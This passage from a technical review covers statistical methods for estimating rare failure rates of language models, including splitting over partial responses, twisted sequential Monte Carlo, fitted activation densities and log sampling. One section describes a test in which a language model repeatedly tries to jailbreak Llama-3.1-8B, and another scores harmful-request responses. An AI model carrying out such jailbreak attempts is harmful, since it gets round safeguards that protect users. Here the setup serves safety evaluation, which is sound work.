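5. It fills the places by drawing from the group's members with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Each copy gets the weight W_b/n_b, where W_b is the group's total weight.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the responses are complete, then adds up the weights of those that fail.

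Liu and colleagues give all occupied groups about the same number of places. A small group of promising responses therefore gains copies with small weights, while a crowded group loses members and the remaining ones get larger weights. Low-scoring responses stay in the population, so a response that looks harmless until its last sentence can still be counted. The model generates as many tokens as it would for N ordinary responses, and scoring the partial responses takes extra compute.

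Suppose four partial responses, A, B, C and D, each have a weight of 0.25, and their chances of ending in failure are 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.4% and 5%. The weighted total is 1.4%. The program puts D in one group and the others in a second, and gives each group two places. D becomes two copies with weight 0.125 each, which together still contribute 1.25%. The other two places go to random draws from A, B and C, with weight 0.375 each. These contribute 0.15% on average, so the expected total is still 1.4%. The actual total varies between 1.33% and 1.55%, depending on the draws.

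If the program groups D with A and B with C instead, the expected total is still 1.4%, but the standard deviation is 62% of the total, compared with 5% for the better grouping. In a quarter of cases D disappears and the total falls to 0.25% or less. In another quarter D fills both places in its group and the total rises above 2.5%.

### Why any grouping is unbiased

As before, let g(t) be the chance that a partial text t ends in failure if the original model completes it. The proof follows the total S = Σᵢ wᵢ g(tᵢ) through a run. At the start every particle is empty, so S equals the failure rate μ for the prompt. Extending a text doesn't change the expected value of S, because g(t) is the average of g over the continuations that the model might write. Copying doesn't change it either, because the expected contribution of a group after copying is

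n_b · (W_b/n_b) · Σᵢ (wᵢ/W_b) g(tᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢ g(tᵢ)

where the sums run over the group's members. At the end g is 1 for failing responses and 0 for the rest, so S is the estimate, and its expected value is μ.

The grouping and the number of places cancel out of this calculation, so the program can choose groups after looking at the current particles, or switch to a different kind of group partway through. The choice can depend on anything known at that point, but not on how the particles will continue.

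### What makes a grouping efficient

For large N, Liu and colleagues derive the variance

Var(μ̂) ≈ (1/N) · [ V₀ + Σₖ Σ_b (π_b²/α_b) H_b ]

The outer sum runs over the points at which the program regroups the particles. At each point, π_b is the probability that the original model's text falls in group b, and α_b is the share of particles that the group receives. H_b is the variance, within the group, of the texts' chances of failure as they will stand at the next regrouping. V₀ is the variance of g after the first few tokens, before any copying. The formula assumes the groups are fixed in advance, but the experiments fit some of them to the current particles, so Liu and colleagues treat the formula as an approximation.

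Ideally, all members of a group would have the same g, so that H_b contained only the randomness of the next few tokens. Forming such groups requires only a way to tell which texts have similar values of g, not the values themselves. The best share of particles for a group is proportional to π_b√H_b. With that allocation, dividing groups more finely never increases the variance in the formula. Finer division can increase it if all groups get equal shares, because every new group takes particles from the others. Doubling the number of groups then reduces the variance only if it cuts the sum of π_b²H_b by more than half.

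No grouping can reduce V₀. Suppose a model refuses a request in its first few words all but once in a million times, and always gives a harmful answer when it doesn't refuse. V₀ alone then equals the variance of plain sampling, and copying happens too late to help. Regrouping after every token doesn't help either if a single token decides between refusing and complying. Importance sampling suits such failures better because it can raise the probability of that token.

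### A learned guide instead of groups

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, apply to language models, replaces the groups with a learned guide ψ. The guide gives each partial text a number that should be roughly proportional to g. The method can also draw tokens from a proposal q instead of the original model. When it extends a text t by a token u, the step weight is

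w = [ p(u | t)/q(u | t) ] · [ ψ(tu)/ψ(t) ]

with ψ = 1 for the empty text. After each token, the program draws a new population from the old one with probabilities proportional to the step weights. At the last token, the judge's verdict (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) replaces ψ(tu). The estimate of μ is the product, over all tokens, of the average step weight.

Without copying, the guide ψ would cancel out, because each of its values appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The product of a particle's step weights would then be its ordinary importance weight times the verdict. Copying favors particles with large step weights, and multiplying by the average weight corrects for this. Zhao and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased for any guide and any number of particles. Their proof treats the entire run, including the choices of which particles to copy, as one draw in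 a larger importance sampling problem.

The result holds only if the last step uses the actual verdict and neither the proposal nor the guide rules out any failure. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states that the guide may be zero for a partial text only if every completion of that text already has zero weight. As with a proposal, an evaluator who trains the guide should freeze it before the final run.

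The estimate of the failure rate is unbiased, but estimates of averages over the failures, such as the share of harmful responses that concern weapons, are biased because they are self-normalized, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes.

The ideal guide is g itself. If the proposal is also proportional to p(u | t) g(tu), the method reduces to the zero-variance proposal described earlier, and every run returns μ exactly. A poor guide leaves the estimator unbiased but can make its variance very large. If the guide undervalues a text by a factor of a thousand relative to the others, that text survives copying about a thousandth as often and has a thousand times the weight when it survives.

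Zhao and colleagues also propose a check on the sampler. Because the estimate is unbiased, its logarithm is on average at most log μ, which gives a lower bound. An exact sample from the target distribution, which here is the original model's distribution over failing responses, gives an upper bound. The gap between the bounds limits how far the sampler can be from the target. Finding a failing response by plain sampling takes 1/μ runs on average, so this check is least practical for the rarest failures.

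### Toxic stories

Liu and colleagues tested Weighted Ensemble on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories. They gave the model the openings of four stories and estimated how often a classifier would rate the next 20 tokens as toxic. They report results over 40 runs with different random seeds. Each run used 14,336 particles and regrouped them every four tokens.

They compared two ways of grouping unfinished texts. One used the classifier's score. The other, a hybrid, started with the model's internal activations, sorted into 12 clusters, and switched to the score later. Waiting to use the score makes sense because the first few words rarely contain anything toxic. In one example, a story about a donkey scored −1.2 after four tokens and −4.1 after eight, then rose to 9.3 when the donkey kicked something. The threshold was 7, so even this mild story counted as toxic.

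The comparison included twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the importance sampling estimator of Angell and colleagues. Both used 10,240 samples for training and 4,096 for the estimate. The table shows the results for a story about a girl who finds an old cabinet. The gain is the number of plain responses that would give the same variance, divided by 14,336 (10,240 + 4,096). For the two methods with a trained proposal, the gain comes from applying Liu and colleagues' formula to their published standard deviations.

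| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Zero estimates | Gain over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, final-layer activations then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% | 0.47 |
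| Angell and colleagues' estimator | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% | 0.62 |

For this story, the best version of splitting needed about 2.2 times fewer responses than plain sampling to reach the same accuracy. Its relative error for a single run was still about 160%, compared with 237% for plain sampling, and reducing that to 10% would take about 3.7 million responses instead of 8.1 million. Grouping by score alone did worse than plain sampling, so copying can waste effort when the score poorly predicts what comes next.

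Liu and colleagues emphasize how close each average came to a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, from 1,048,576 plain responses. That reference comes from about 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%. The differences of 4.2% for the hybrid and 10.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo are both well within that error. The averages are also uncertain. Even over 40 runs, the hybrid's average has a standard error of about 25% of the reference. The shares of zero estimates for Weighted Ensemble are all multiples of 1/34, which suggests that its rows come from 34 runs. Since Weighted Ensemble is unbiased under every grouping, its average differs from the true rate only by chance, and the spread between runs is the better measure of quality.

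But the spread is also hard to measure. When Liu and colleagues used activations from the second layer instead of the fourth and last, the average estimate for the cabinet story was 5.7 times the reference. The published figures are consistent with one run estimating about 0.2%, more than 170 times the reference, while the other runs were ordinary. By the gain formula, this version is about 160 times worse than plain sampling. Versions that look better may not have had such a run yet.

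Another story, which begins "Once upon a time, there was a", shows the opposite error. Grouping by score alone had a gain of 23.6, but its average estimate was 87.6% below the reference. The runs agreed because nearly all of them missed most of the failure probability, and that agreement counts as precision in the formula.

The effective sample size is not a reliable guide to the error here, because the failing responses are mostly copies with a few shared ancestors. In the best version for the cabinet story, the effective sample size for the failing responses was about 750, which would correspond to a relative error of under 4% if they were independent, but the estimates scattered by 160%.

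### Harmful requests

The second test used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with one StrongREJECT request per model in each of six categories. Responses had up to 256 tokens, and the program regrouped 1,024 particles every 16 tokens. The hybrid switched from activations to the score after token 96. Each result comes from only five runs, and the reference rates come from 10,000 plain responses. The table shows averages and standard deviations, in percent, for three requests to Llama. The last column gives the standard deviation that an estimate from 1,024 plain responses would have at the reference rate.

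| Request | Reference | Hybrid Weighted Ensemble | Angell and colleagues' estimator | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Plain sampling, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59 | 2.23 ± 0.52 | 1.79 ± 0.63 | 1.18 ± 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79 | 3.19 ± 0.76 | 2.13 ± 0.72 | 0.79 ± 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.07 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0 | 0.16 |

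The hybrid's estimates were the closest to the reference for all 12 combinations of model and category. For the two more common failures in the table, though, they varied at least as much as plain sampling estimates would. The hybrid shows an advantage over plain sampling only for illegal goods, where its smaller standard deviation corresponds to about a fivefold gain, though this figure is rough because it comes from only five runs.

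The competing methods used 768 of their 1,024 responses for training, leaving 256 for the estimate. At a failure rate of 0.25%, 768 plain responses contain about two failures to learn from. Liu and colleagues also describe both estimates as ordinary importance sampling from independent draws, so the results may not show what twisted sequential Monte Carlo can do with copying. The comparison mainly shows that training a proposal is a poor use of so few responses. Weighted Ensemble was also faster. On Llama with one graphics card, it took 90 minutes per experiment, compared with 109 for the twisted method and 176 for Angell and colleagues' estimator.

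The hybrid needs access to the model's activations. An evaluator who can only ask a service to continue partial responses can still group them by score, or by the output of a separate text-embedding model. The estimate remains unbiased, but its variance may exceed that of plain sampling, as the cabinet story shows.

### When the definition of failure widens

Evaluators sometimes decide after a run that milder responses should count as failures too. The final weights in Weighted Ensemble don't depend on the definition of failure, so the program can judge the stored responses again and add up the weights of those that fail under the new definition. The new estimate is unbiased for any definition chosen without reference to those responses, although the groups may suit the new definition less well.

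To test this, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for a story about a rhinoceros from 5 to 3, which raised the reference estimate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The hybrid's stored samples gave 2.85 × 10⁻⁴, and grouping by score alone gave 3.30 × 10⁻⁴. The estimates from both trained proposals were about 60% too low, although they had been within 8% of the reference at the original threshold. The new reference is based on about 300 toxic stories, which gives it an error of about 6%, too small to explain the gap.

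A proposal trained for the old failures rarely produces the new ones. If ρ is the share of the widened failure rate that is new and η is the proposal's probability of producing a new failure, then an estimate from n reused samples has a squared relative error of at least (ρ²/η − 1)/n. In the rhinoceros test, ρ is about 0.85, so if one in 1,000 of the proposal's samples were a new failure, an estimate from 4,096 samples would have a relative error of at least 42%. Liu and colleagues point out that an ideal proposal for the old definition never produces the new failures, so reusing its samples gives a biased estimate. In practice, proposals usually give every output some probability, so reusing samples increases the variance rather than causing bias.

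### From the user's prompt to the model's reply

So far the prompt has been fixed, but a particle can also be a partial conversation. A model simulating the user writes the prompt token by token, and the model under test then writes the reply. The program can copy and drop particles during both parts. The proof of unbiasedness still applies if g is the chance of failure from the current point onward, averaged over the rest of the prompt as well as the reply. The program then estimates the failure rate over the user model's whole input distribution without computing p(x).

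Suppose that one prompt in 100 begins with a sensitive topic, that one in 100 of those becomes dangerous, and that the model fails on 1% of dangerous prompts, so the failure rate is one in a million. With 10,000 particles, about 100 reach the sensitive topic. The program turns them into 5,000 copies, each with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁶, and about 50 of these become dangerous. It turns those 50 into 5,000 copies, each with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and about 50 replies fail. The weights of the failures add up to about one in a million.

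The relative error is about 22%. Plain sampling would need around 20 million conversations to match it. The example assumes that the program recognizes sensitive and dangerous prompts perfectly while they are still being written. If the danger becomes clear only at the prompt's last word, there is no earlier point at which to make copies.

Prompts differ in length, so some particles may already be in the reply while others are still in the prompt. The program can group these separately. In longer conversations, it can continue through further turns. If the model is an agent, each copy also needs its own copy of the environment, such as the files and running programs on a test computer, so that it can continue independently of the others.

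Under greedy decoding, g is already 0 or 1 once the prompt is complete, so copying during the reply adds nothing. Splitting can then help only while the user model is writing the prompt. If the prompt is fixed too, a single run shows whether the model fails. At very low temperatures, copying during the reply adds little, because the copies mostly stay identical.

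## Replacing text with a fitted density over activations

Importance sampling and splitting over text both have to reach a failing text at least once, which is practically impossible in cases like ARC's hash example. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't need a failing text. They ran the model on prompts drawn from the input distribution, fitted a probability distribution to its activations or logits, and calculated how much of the fitted distribution lies where the model fails. This method also doesn't require knowing the probability of any prompt.

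Under greedy decoding, the next token depends only on the model's last activation vector. In the benchmark's small transformers, this vector has 512 entries, and a matrix multiplication turns it into logits. The vectors that give the target token the highest logit form a fixed region, and the failure rate is the probability that a random prompt's vector is in that region.

### Recombining components

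Wu and Hilton's main activation method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits each vector into two components and recombines them:

1. The program runs 65,536 random prompts and records the last activation vector for each.
2. It whitens the vectors, which means transforming them so that every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. It finds the shortest whitened vector for which the model outputs the target token.
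4. It splits every vector into a component a along that direction and a remainder b.
5. It combines every a with every b and reports the share of combinations that fall in the failure region.

This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. For a given b, the failing values of a form a single interval, so the program counts them using a sorted list instead of checking each vector. The same prompts can be used for every target token.

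The gain depends on how evenly the two components contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton give examples in which a and b are independent standard normal variables and the failure rate is p. If the failure depends on a alone, recombining doesn't help, and the method needs about 1/p prompts. If it depends on a + b, about 1/√p are enough. For a failure rate of one in a billion, the method then needs about 32,000 prompts instead of a billion. If b counts twice as much as a, it needs about 100,000.

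ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a more extreme example. If a failure requires three independent conditions, each true for one prompt in a million, its rate is 10⁻¹⁸, yet about 3 million samples are enough to estimate it.

Such savings require the components to be independent, and whitening only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose a and b are each 1 or −1 for ordinary prompts, but one prompt in 10,000 has an unusual format that makes each of them 10 or −10. If the signs are independent coin flips, the correlation between a and b is zero, but they are still dependent because a is large only when b is.

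Recombining the components can make the estimated failure rate too low or too high, and running more prompts doesn't correct either error. If the model fails when both components are 10, the true rate is one in 40,000. Each component is 10 for one prompt in 20,000, so recombining gives one in 400 million, which is 10,000 times too low. If the model instead fails when a is 10 and b is 1 or −1, no prompt triggers the failure, but recombining gives a rate of about one in 20,000.

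Wu and Hilton found this kind of limit in practice. With far more than 65,536 prompts, the method's error fell but levelled off above that of importance sampling. They attribute the remaining error to the independence assumption, because error from an uneven split would have disappeared with enough prompts.

### A Gaussian fitted to one number

Their other activation method, Gaussian Logit Difference, is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's logit falls below the highest logit on each prompt, fits a normal distribution to these shortfalls, and calculates the probability that the shortfall is zero or less.

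If the shortfall averages 12 with a standard deviation of 2, the normal curve gives a failure rate of about one in a billion. But suppose one prompt in a million contains a phrase that reduces the average shortfall to zero. Half of those prompts fail, so the true rate is about 500 times higher. A sample of 65,536 prompts has a 94% chance of containing none of them, in which case the fitted curve doesn't account for them.

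The table shows the average errors over the eight input distributions, measured as in the earlier comparison, with zero as a perfect score.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian logit difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined components | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token reweighting | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random walk through prompts | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

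The Gaussian method barely beat the constant guess, even though Wu and Hilton had fitted the constants in its formula to the known rates.

### Splitting over activation vectors

Parulekar and Liu use adaptive splitting instead of recombination, with activation vectors as particles. Using these vectors avoids two of the main problems with text, because they can change by arbitrarily small amounts and their scores rarely tie.

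Parulekar and Liu take each vector just before the model's final normalization. That step rescales the vector, so the moves don't have to keep it at a fixed scale. A few coordinates of the raw vectors vary far more than the others. Whitening puts the coordinates on a similar scale, so one step size works for every direction.

They then choose a density for the whitened vectors, which they call the prior. It treats the coordinates as independent and gives each a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom:

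π(u) ∝ ∏ⱼ (1 + uⱼ²/5)⁻³

This distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The probability that a coordinate exceeds 6 is about one in 1,100, compared with one in a billion for a standard normal variable.

The score is again the target's logit minus the highest other logit. The program starts with 2,000 real activation vectors and sets each level so that 40% of the particles survive. After copying the survivors, it makes 900 moves per particle, each in three steps:

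1. It suggests u′ = u + h ∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ, where h is the step size and ξ is a vector of fresh standard normal numbers.
2. If u′ scores below the current level, it rejects the move.
3. Otherwise it applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule, with π in place of p.

This is the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm with a level test added. Coordinate j of the gradient of the log density above is −6uⱼ/(5 + uⱼ²), which pulls particles back toward ordinary activations. The gradient contains no information about the failure, so only the rising levels bring the particles closer to it. The only parts of the model that run during the moves are its final normalization and logit calculation.

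Parulekar and Liu chose these settings using target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, which are high enough for plain sampling to measure. Replacing the Student-t density with a Gaussian, with everything else matched, multiplied the loss by a median of 5.12. Moves that didn't use the gradient roughly doubled the loss, even with twice as many steps.

### Less bias, more scatter

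Parulekar and Liu tested the method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, without the correction curves. Importance sampling over prompts often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and recombining components usually gave estimates that were too high. The splitting estimates were centered closer to the true rates. Under a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting's average loss was 74% lower than recombination's on the one-layer model, nearly the same on the two-layer model, and 41% lower on the four-layer model. Recombination did better than splitting under a loss that penalizes underestimates more heavily.

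Repeated splitting runs can agree closely on an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000. Parulekar and Liu repeated the estimates five times for 264 target tokens, in ten combinations of model and input distribution. Runs for the same token typically differed by about 25% or less, but the errors across tokens had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the combination, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for recombination. The upper end partly reflects 24 tokens that they added because the first estimates had been far too low.

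The worst underestimates came from hexadecimal prompts, and Parulekar and Liu attribute them mainly to the fitted density. Slow moves are a less likely cause, because successive scores became nearly unrelated within tens of the 900 available moves. This check can't detect a region that the particles never reach, but changing the density had a large effect. On the two-layer model, they counted how many of 12 hexadecimal target tokens had estimates at least 1,000 times too low. There were 11 with a Gaussian density. With Student-t densities, there were six at ten degrees of freedom, one at five and none at three, which gives the heaviest tails.

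They also tried a density in which the coordinates share a heavy tail, so that one large value makes other large values more likely, as in the example of a and b. This density eliminated the one severe underestimate that remained at five degrees of freedom. Because that improvement involved only one token, it is weak evidence for this density in particular, but the effect of heavier tails is clear.

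The published pseudocode also has a mismatch in variance, since its Student-t distribution gives each coordinate a variance of 5/3, while the whitened real activations have a variance of 1. The program measures the first level's probability on real activations and the later ones on particles that have moved under the fitted density, so the final product combines probabilities from two different distributions.

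The method also takes a lot of compute on these small models. One estimate for the two-layer model took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 for recombination, 72 for token reweighting and 132 for the random walk. By Parulekar and Liu's operation counts, one estimate takes as much arithmetic as about 8 million plain samples. Plain sampling covers all 256 target tokens in one run, but splitting needs a separate estimate for each. Estimating them all by splitting therefore takes as much arithmetic as about 2 billion plain samples, nearly half the number used to compute the reference values. Splitting should compare better on large models, where the final logit calculation is a small part of the computation.

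### Vectors that no prompt produces

A more basic problem, even if the tails fit well, is that the sampler almost surely never draws an activation vector that a prompt produces. There are only finitely many prompts of up to a given length (a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁹ prompts of 34 tokens), and each produces one vector. A continuous density gives any finite set of points a probability of zero. Splitting can therefore give an unbiased estimate of the failure probability under the fitted density that is still wrong for the failure probability on text.

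A continuous density can still approximate the share of prompts in a region, but the approximation can be much worse in the tails. For example, a normal curve with the same mean and variance as the number of heads in 20 coin flips gives exactly ten heads a probability of 17.7%, close to the true 17.6%. For 20 heads, the area above 19.5 is about 11 in a million, while the true probability is about one in a million. The area above 20.5, which corresponds to 21 or more heads, is more than one in a million, although that outcome is impossible.

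More particles and better moves would only make the estimate of the area under the fitted curve more precise. Importance weights can't correct the error either, because the fitted density gives every real activation vector a probability of zero, which violates the support condition.

Parulekar and Liu acknowledge this gap but reply that their approximation is "explicit, tunable, and replaceable", whereas recombination builds the independence assumption into the procedure. They fit the density to activations from real prompts to keep the particles close to realistic activations, and they recommend using the estimates as diagnostic evidence alongside tests on real inputs.

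The hexadecimal test supports their reply, since replacing the density helped. But Parulekar and Liu could tell which density was better because they already had failure rates from 4.3 billion plain samples to compare against. For a new failure, an evaluator can check the density only at rates that plain sampling can measure, and has to assume that it also fits much rarer events.

An evaluator can avoid this bias by using activations only to group partial responses, as in the hybrid method of Liu and colleagues.

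### A score learned from a safety classifier

A jailbreak has no single target logit to use as a score, so *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds a score from the activations of Llama Guard 3, a classifier that labels responses as safe or unsafe. It averages the activations in the classifier's last hidden layer, compresses them to 64 numbers, and uses the position along the direction in which these numbers vary most. Quantiles of this score set the levels.

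A high score doesn't always mean that the judge would call the response a failure. The method therefore estimates the probability of an event A, that the score exceeds a threshold, and then corrects it:

P(failure) = P(A) · P(failure | A) / P(A | failure)

Suppose 2 in 100,000 responses exceed the threshold, 90% of those are failures, and they make up a quarter of all failures. The failure rate is then 7.2 in 100,000. The formula is exact, but estimating the correction requires labeled failures from the right distribution, which are hard to collect when the failure is truly rare. When Wang and colleagues reused a correction from one type of jailbreak for another, the estimate was 0.58 times the target value. After they refitted the correction on labeled examples of the new type, the ratio was 1.03.

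In the main test, one language model repeatedly tried to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B and succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues made this a rare event by multiplying the success rate by an assumed share of malicious users, such as one in 1,000. An evaluator could use plain sampling to estimate a 5% success rate to within 10% of its value from about 1,900 attempts, then multiply by the same share. The test therefore doesn't show whether the method can estimate failures that are rare in the model itself.

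The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the references were uncertain by about 28%. If 28% is the half-width of a 95% interval, an independent estimate would typically differ from the reference by 11% or more. The close match therefore suggests that the estimates and references share data, and is not good evidence that the estimates are accurate to 2.6%.

The choice of score also mattered a lot. A score based on distance from known failures had worked well on handwritten digits, but here its average error was 57%. Its estimates stayed at about 0.7 times the reference as the sample grew from 20,000 to 500,000.

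Wang and colleagues prove that the final estimate has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true value, provided no level's estimate is too high on average. The same is true of any unbiased estimator that is never negative, including plain sampling. The guarantee would hold even for an estimator that always returned zero, because it doesn't limit underestimates, which matter more for a safety claim.

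### Networks with a known Gaussian input

Fitting is unnecessary if the evaluator can derive the distribution of activations from the input distribution and the network's weights. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, do this for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate matrix multiplications with a fixed nonlinear function. The weights are random but known to the program, and the inputs are independent standard normal variables. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not Gabriel Wu, who worked on the benchmark.)

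Their program starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without ever running the network on an input. It also tracks higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. It calculates the effect of matrix multiplications on the cumulants exactly and approximates the effect of the nonlinear function with a series cut off after a certain order.

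For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that the mean squared error shrinks as the network gets wider, and faster if the program tracks more orders. To reach a given small error, their best version needs less computation than plain sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial nonlinear functions, but the experiments mostly used a standard non-polynomial one.

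In a rare-event test, the program estimated how often a value inside a network of width 256 with four hidden layers would exceed 3. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 plain samples, it had a relative error below 30% for probabilities around two in a million. Plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to be that accurate. In a deeper network with eight hidden layers, however, tracking cumulants up to the fourth order gave worse results than plain sampling.

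Neither assumption holds for a deployed language model, whose weights come from training and whose inputs are text. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that some higher-order departures from a Gaussian can become much more important in a trained network. The researchers hope to give the program information about which ones to track and to update it during training. Wu and colleagues also list as an open problem how to handle input distributions that the evaluator can sample from but cannot describe with a formula.

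## When only a log of past prompts is available

Developers usually care most about the failure rate on real traffic, but often have only a log of past prompts to measure it. The simplest way to use a log is to replay it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They cut ChatGPT conversations off after a user message, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and had another model grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Across three releases, most of the forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release.

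Replaying a log of past prompts is plain sampling and requires as many samples. If failures are too rare to count this way, the evaluator can replace the log with a model of it, use the log to learn importance weights, choose which logged prompts to test, or extrapolate the failure rate.

### A language model as the input distribution

A language model fitted to the log can generate new prompts and compute the probability of each, so all the earlier methods for prompts apply. But they then estimate the failure rate on the fitted model's prompts, and that rate may differ greatly from the rate on real prompts.

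Write p for the real distribution and p̂ for the fitted one. Their total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of prompts. Since r(x) is between 0 and 1, the two failure rates satisfy

|μ − μ̂| = |Σₓ (p(x) − p̂(x)) r(x)| ≤ TV

A distance of 0.01 would be an excellent fit, since someone guessing whether a prompt was real or generated would be right at most 50.5% of the time. Yet if the failure rate on generated prompts is one in a million, the rate on real prompts can be anything from zero to just over 1%. It is about 1% if 1% of real prompts are of a kind that the fitted model never writes and the tested model always fails on. It is zero if users never send the prompts that cause failures. To guarantee a relative error below 10%, the distance would have to be below 10⁻⁷. A log of a million prompts can't confirm that, because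 a difference of that size affects only one prompt in ten million.

Training a language model minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real distribution, which gives a different guarantee, but one too weak to be useful. Suppose the fitted model's average loss per token is only 0.01 above the lowest possible value. Over a 50-token prompt, this adds up to a divergence of 0.5, which still allows a true failure rate of up to 5% when the estimate is one in a million. The evaluator also can't measure the excess loss, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on real traffic. In a related result, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that however small the divergence between two distributions, the risk level that one prompt in n exceeds can differ between them by any amount once n is large enough.

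These are worst cases, and a fitted model may do much better if the failures depend on features of common prompts. It can also generate dangerous prompts that aren't in the log. But the frequency it gives them comes from its other training data and how it generalizes, since the log has no examples to count.

### Learning the weights with a classifier

An importance weight requires only the ratio p(x)/q(x), and a classifier can estimate that ratio without knowing either density. The evaluator mixes equal numbers of prompts from the log and from a proposal q, and trains a classifier to predict the probability c(x) that the prompt x came from the log. The best possible classifier has

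c(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), so p(x)/q(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x))

A prompt with a 20% chance of having come from the log gets a weight of 0.25. The proposal can be any source of prompts, including a contractor's service that doesn't provide probabilities.

The classifier is likely to be least accurate on the failing prompts. Suppose these make up one in a million real prompts and 30% of the proposal's. Their average weight should be 3.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the classifier must be almost certain that they are not from the log, and the tiny probability it leaves for the log must be accurate. Training does little to correct errors in that probability, because it minimizes a loss averaged over all prompts. If the estimated weight is 100 times too small at every failing prompt, the expected loss rises by only about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the estimated failure rate is 100 times too low.

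A log of a million prompts contains one such prompt on average, and 37% of such logs contain none. When a log contains none, the training loss keeps falling as the ratio for failing prompts approaches zero. Checking that the weights average one would barely detect this problem, as with errors in token probabilities.

The method suits smaller differences, such as those between last month's prompts and this month's, if both samples contain many prompts of every kind that matters.

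### Choosing which entries to test

If the evaluator treats the log itself as the input distribution, no density of text is necessary. The target is then the average of r(xᵢ) over the log's N entries. Testing every entry may cost too much, for example if experts must judge the replies or each test is a long agent task. The evaluator can instead select entry i with a probability πᵢ, which may depend on anything known about the entry beforehand, and report

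μ̂ = (1/N) Σ fᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected entries and fᵢ is 1 if the model fails on entry i and 0 otherwise. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Entry i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then contributes r(xᵢ)/πᵢ on average, so its expected contribution is

πᵢ · r(xᵢ)/πᵢ = r(xᵢ)

The estimate is therefore unbiased for the failure rate on the log if πᵢ is positive for every entry on which the model can fail. This is the support condition again, but here the evaluator can ensure it by giving every entry some chance of selection. The weights contain no estimation error, because the evaluator chose the probabilities.

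Suppose a filter that uses little compute flags 10,000 of a million logged prompts as risky. The evaluator tests the model on 1,000 prompts drawn at random from the flagged group and 1,000 drawn at random from the rest.

| Part of the log | Prompts | Tested | Failures | Prompts each test represents | Contribution to the failure rate | 95% upper bound on the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
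| Flagged | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Unflagged | 990,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 990 | 0 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

The 20 failures represent about 200 failing prompts in the log, so the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁴. But by the 3/n rule, up to 0.3% of the unflagged prompts could also fail, which would add up to 15 times the estimate. A single failure among the unflagged tests would have added about 10⁻³, five times the estimate. If the unflagged part contains 100 failing prompts, the true rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴, but about 90% of such evaluations would find none of those 100.

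The variance of the estimate is lowest when the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, a rule called Neyman allocation. If the unflagged group contains 100 failing prompts, it gets 88% of the tests under this rule, even though a test is more likely to find a failure among the flagged prompts.

The failures a filter misses also limit how much it can reduce the number of tests needed. If it misses a tenth of all failures, the variance for a given number of tests can't fall much below a tenth of plain sampling's, however the tests are divided between flagged and unflagged prompts. Matching plain sampling's precision therefore takes at least about a tenth as many tests.

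Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year to measure what share of views goes to posts that break a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which selects posts with probabilities based on their number of views times a risk score. The score includes a small constant so that every post has some chance of being selected. A poor risk score then widens the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate.

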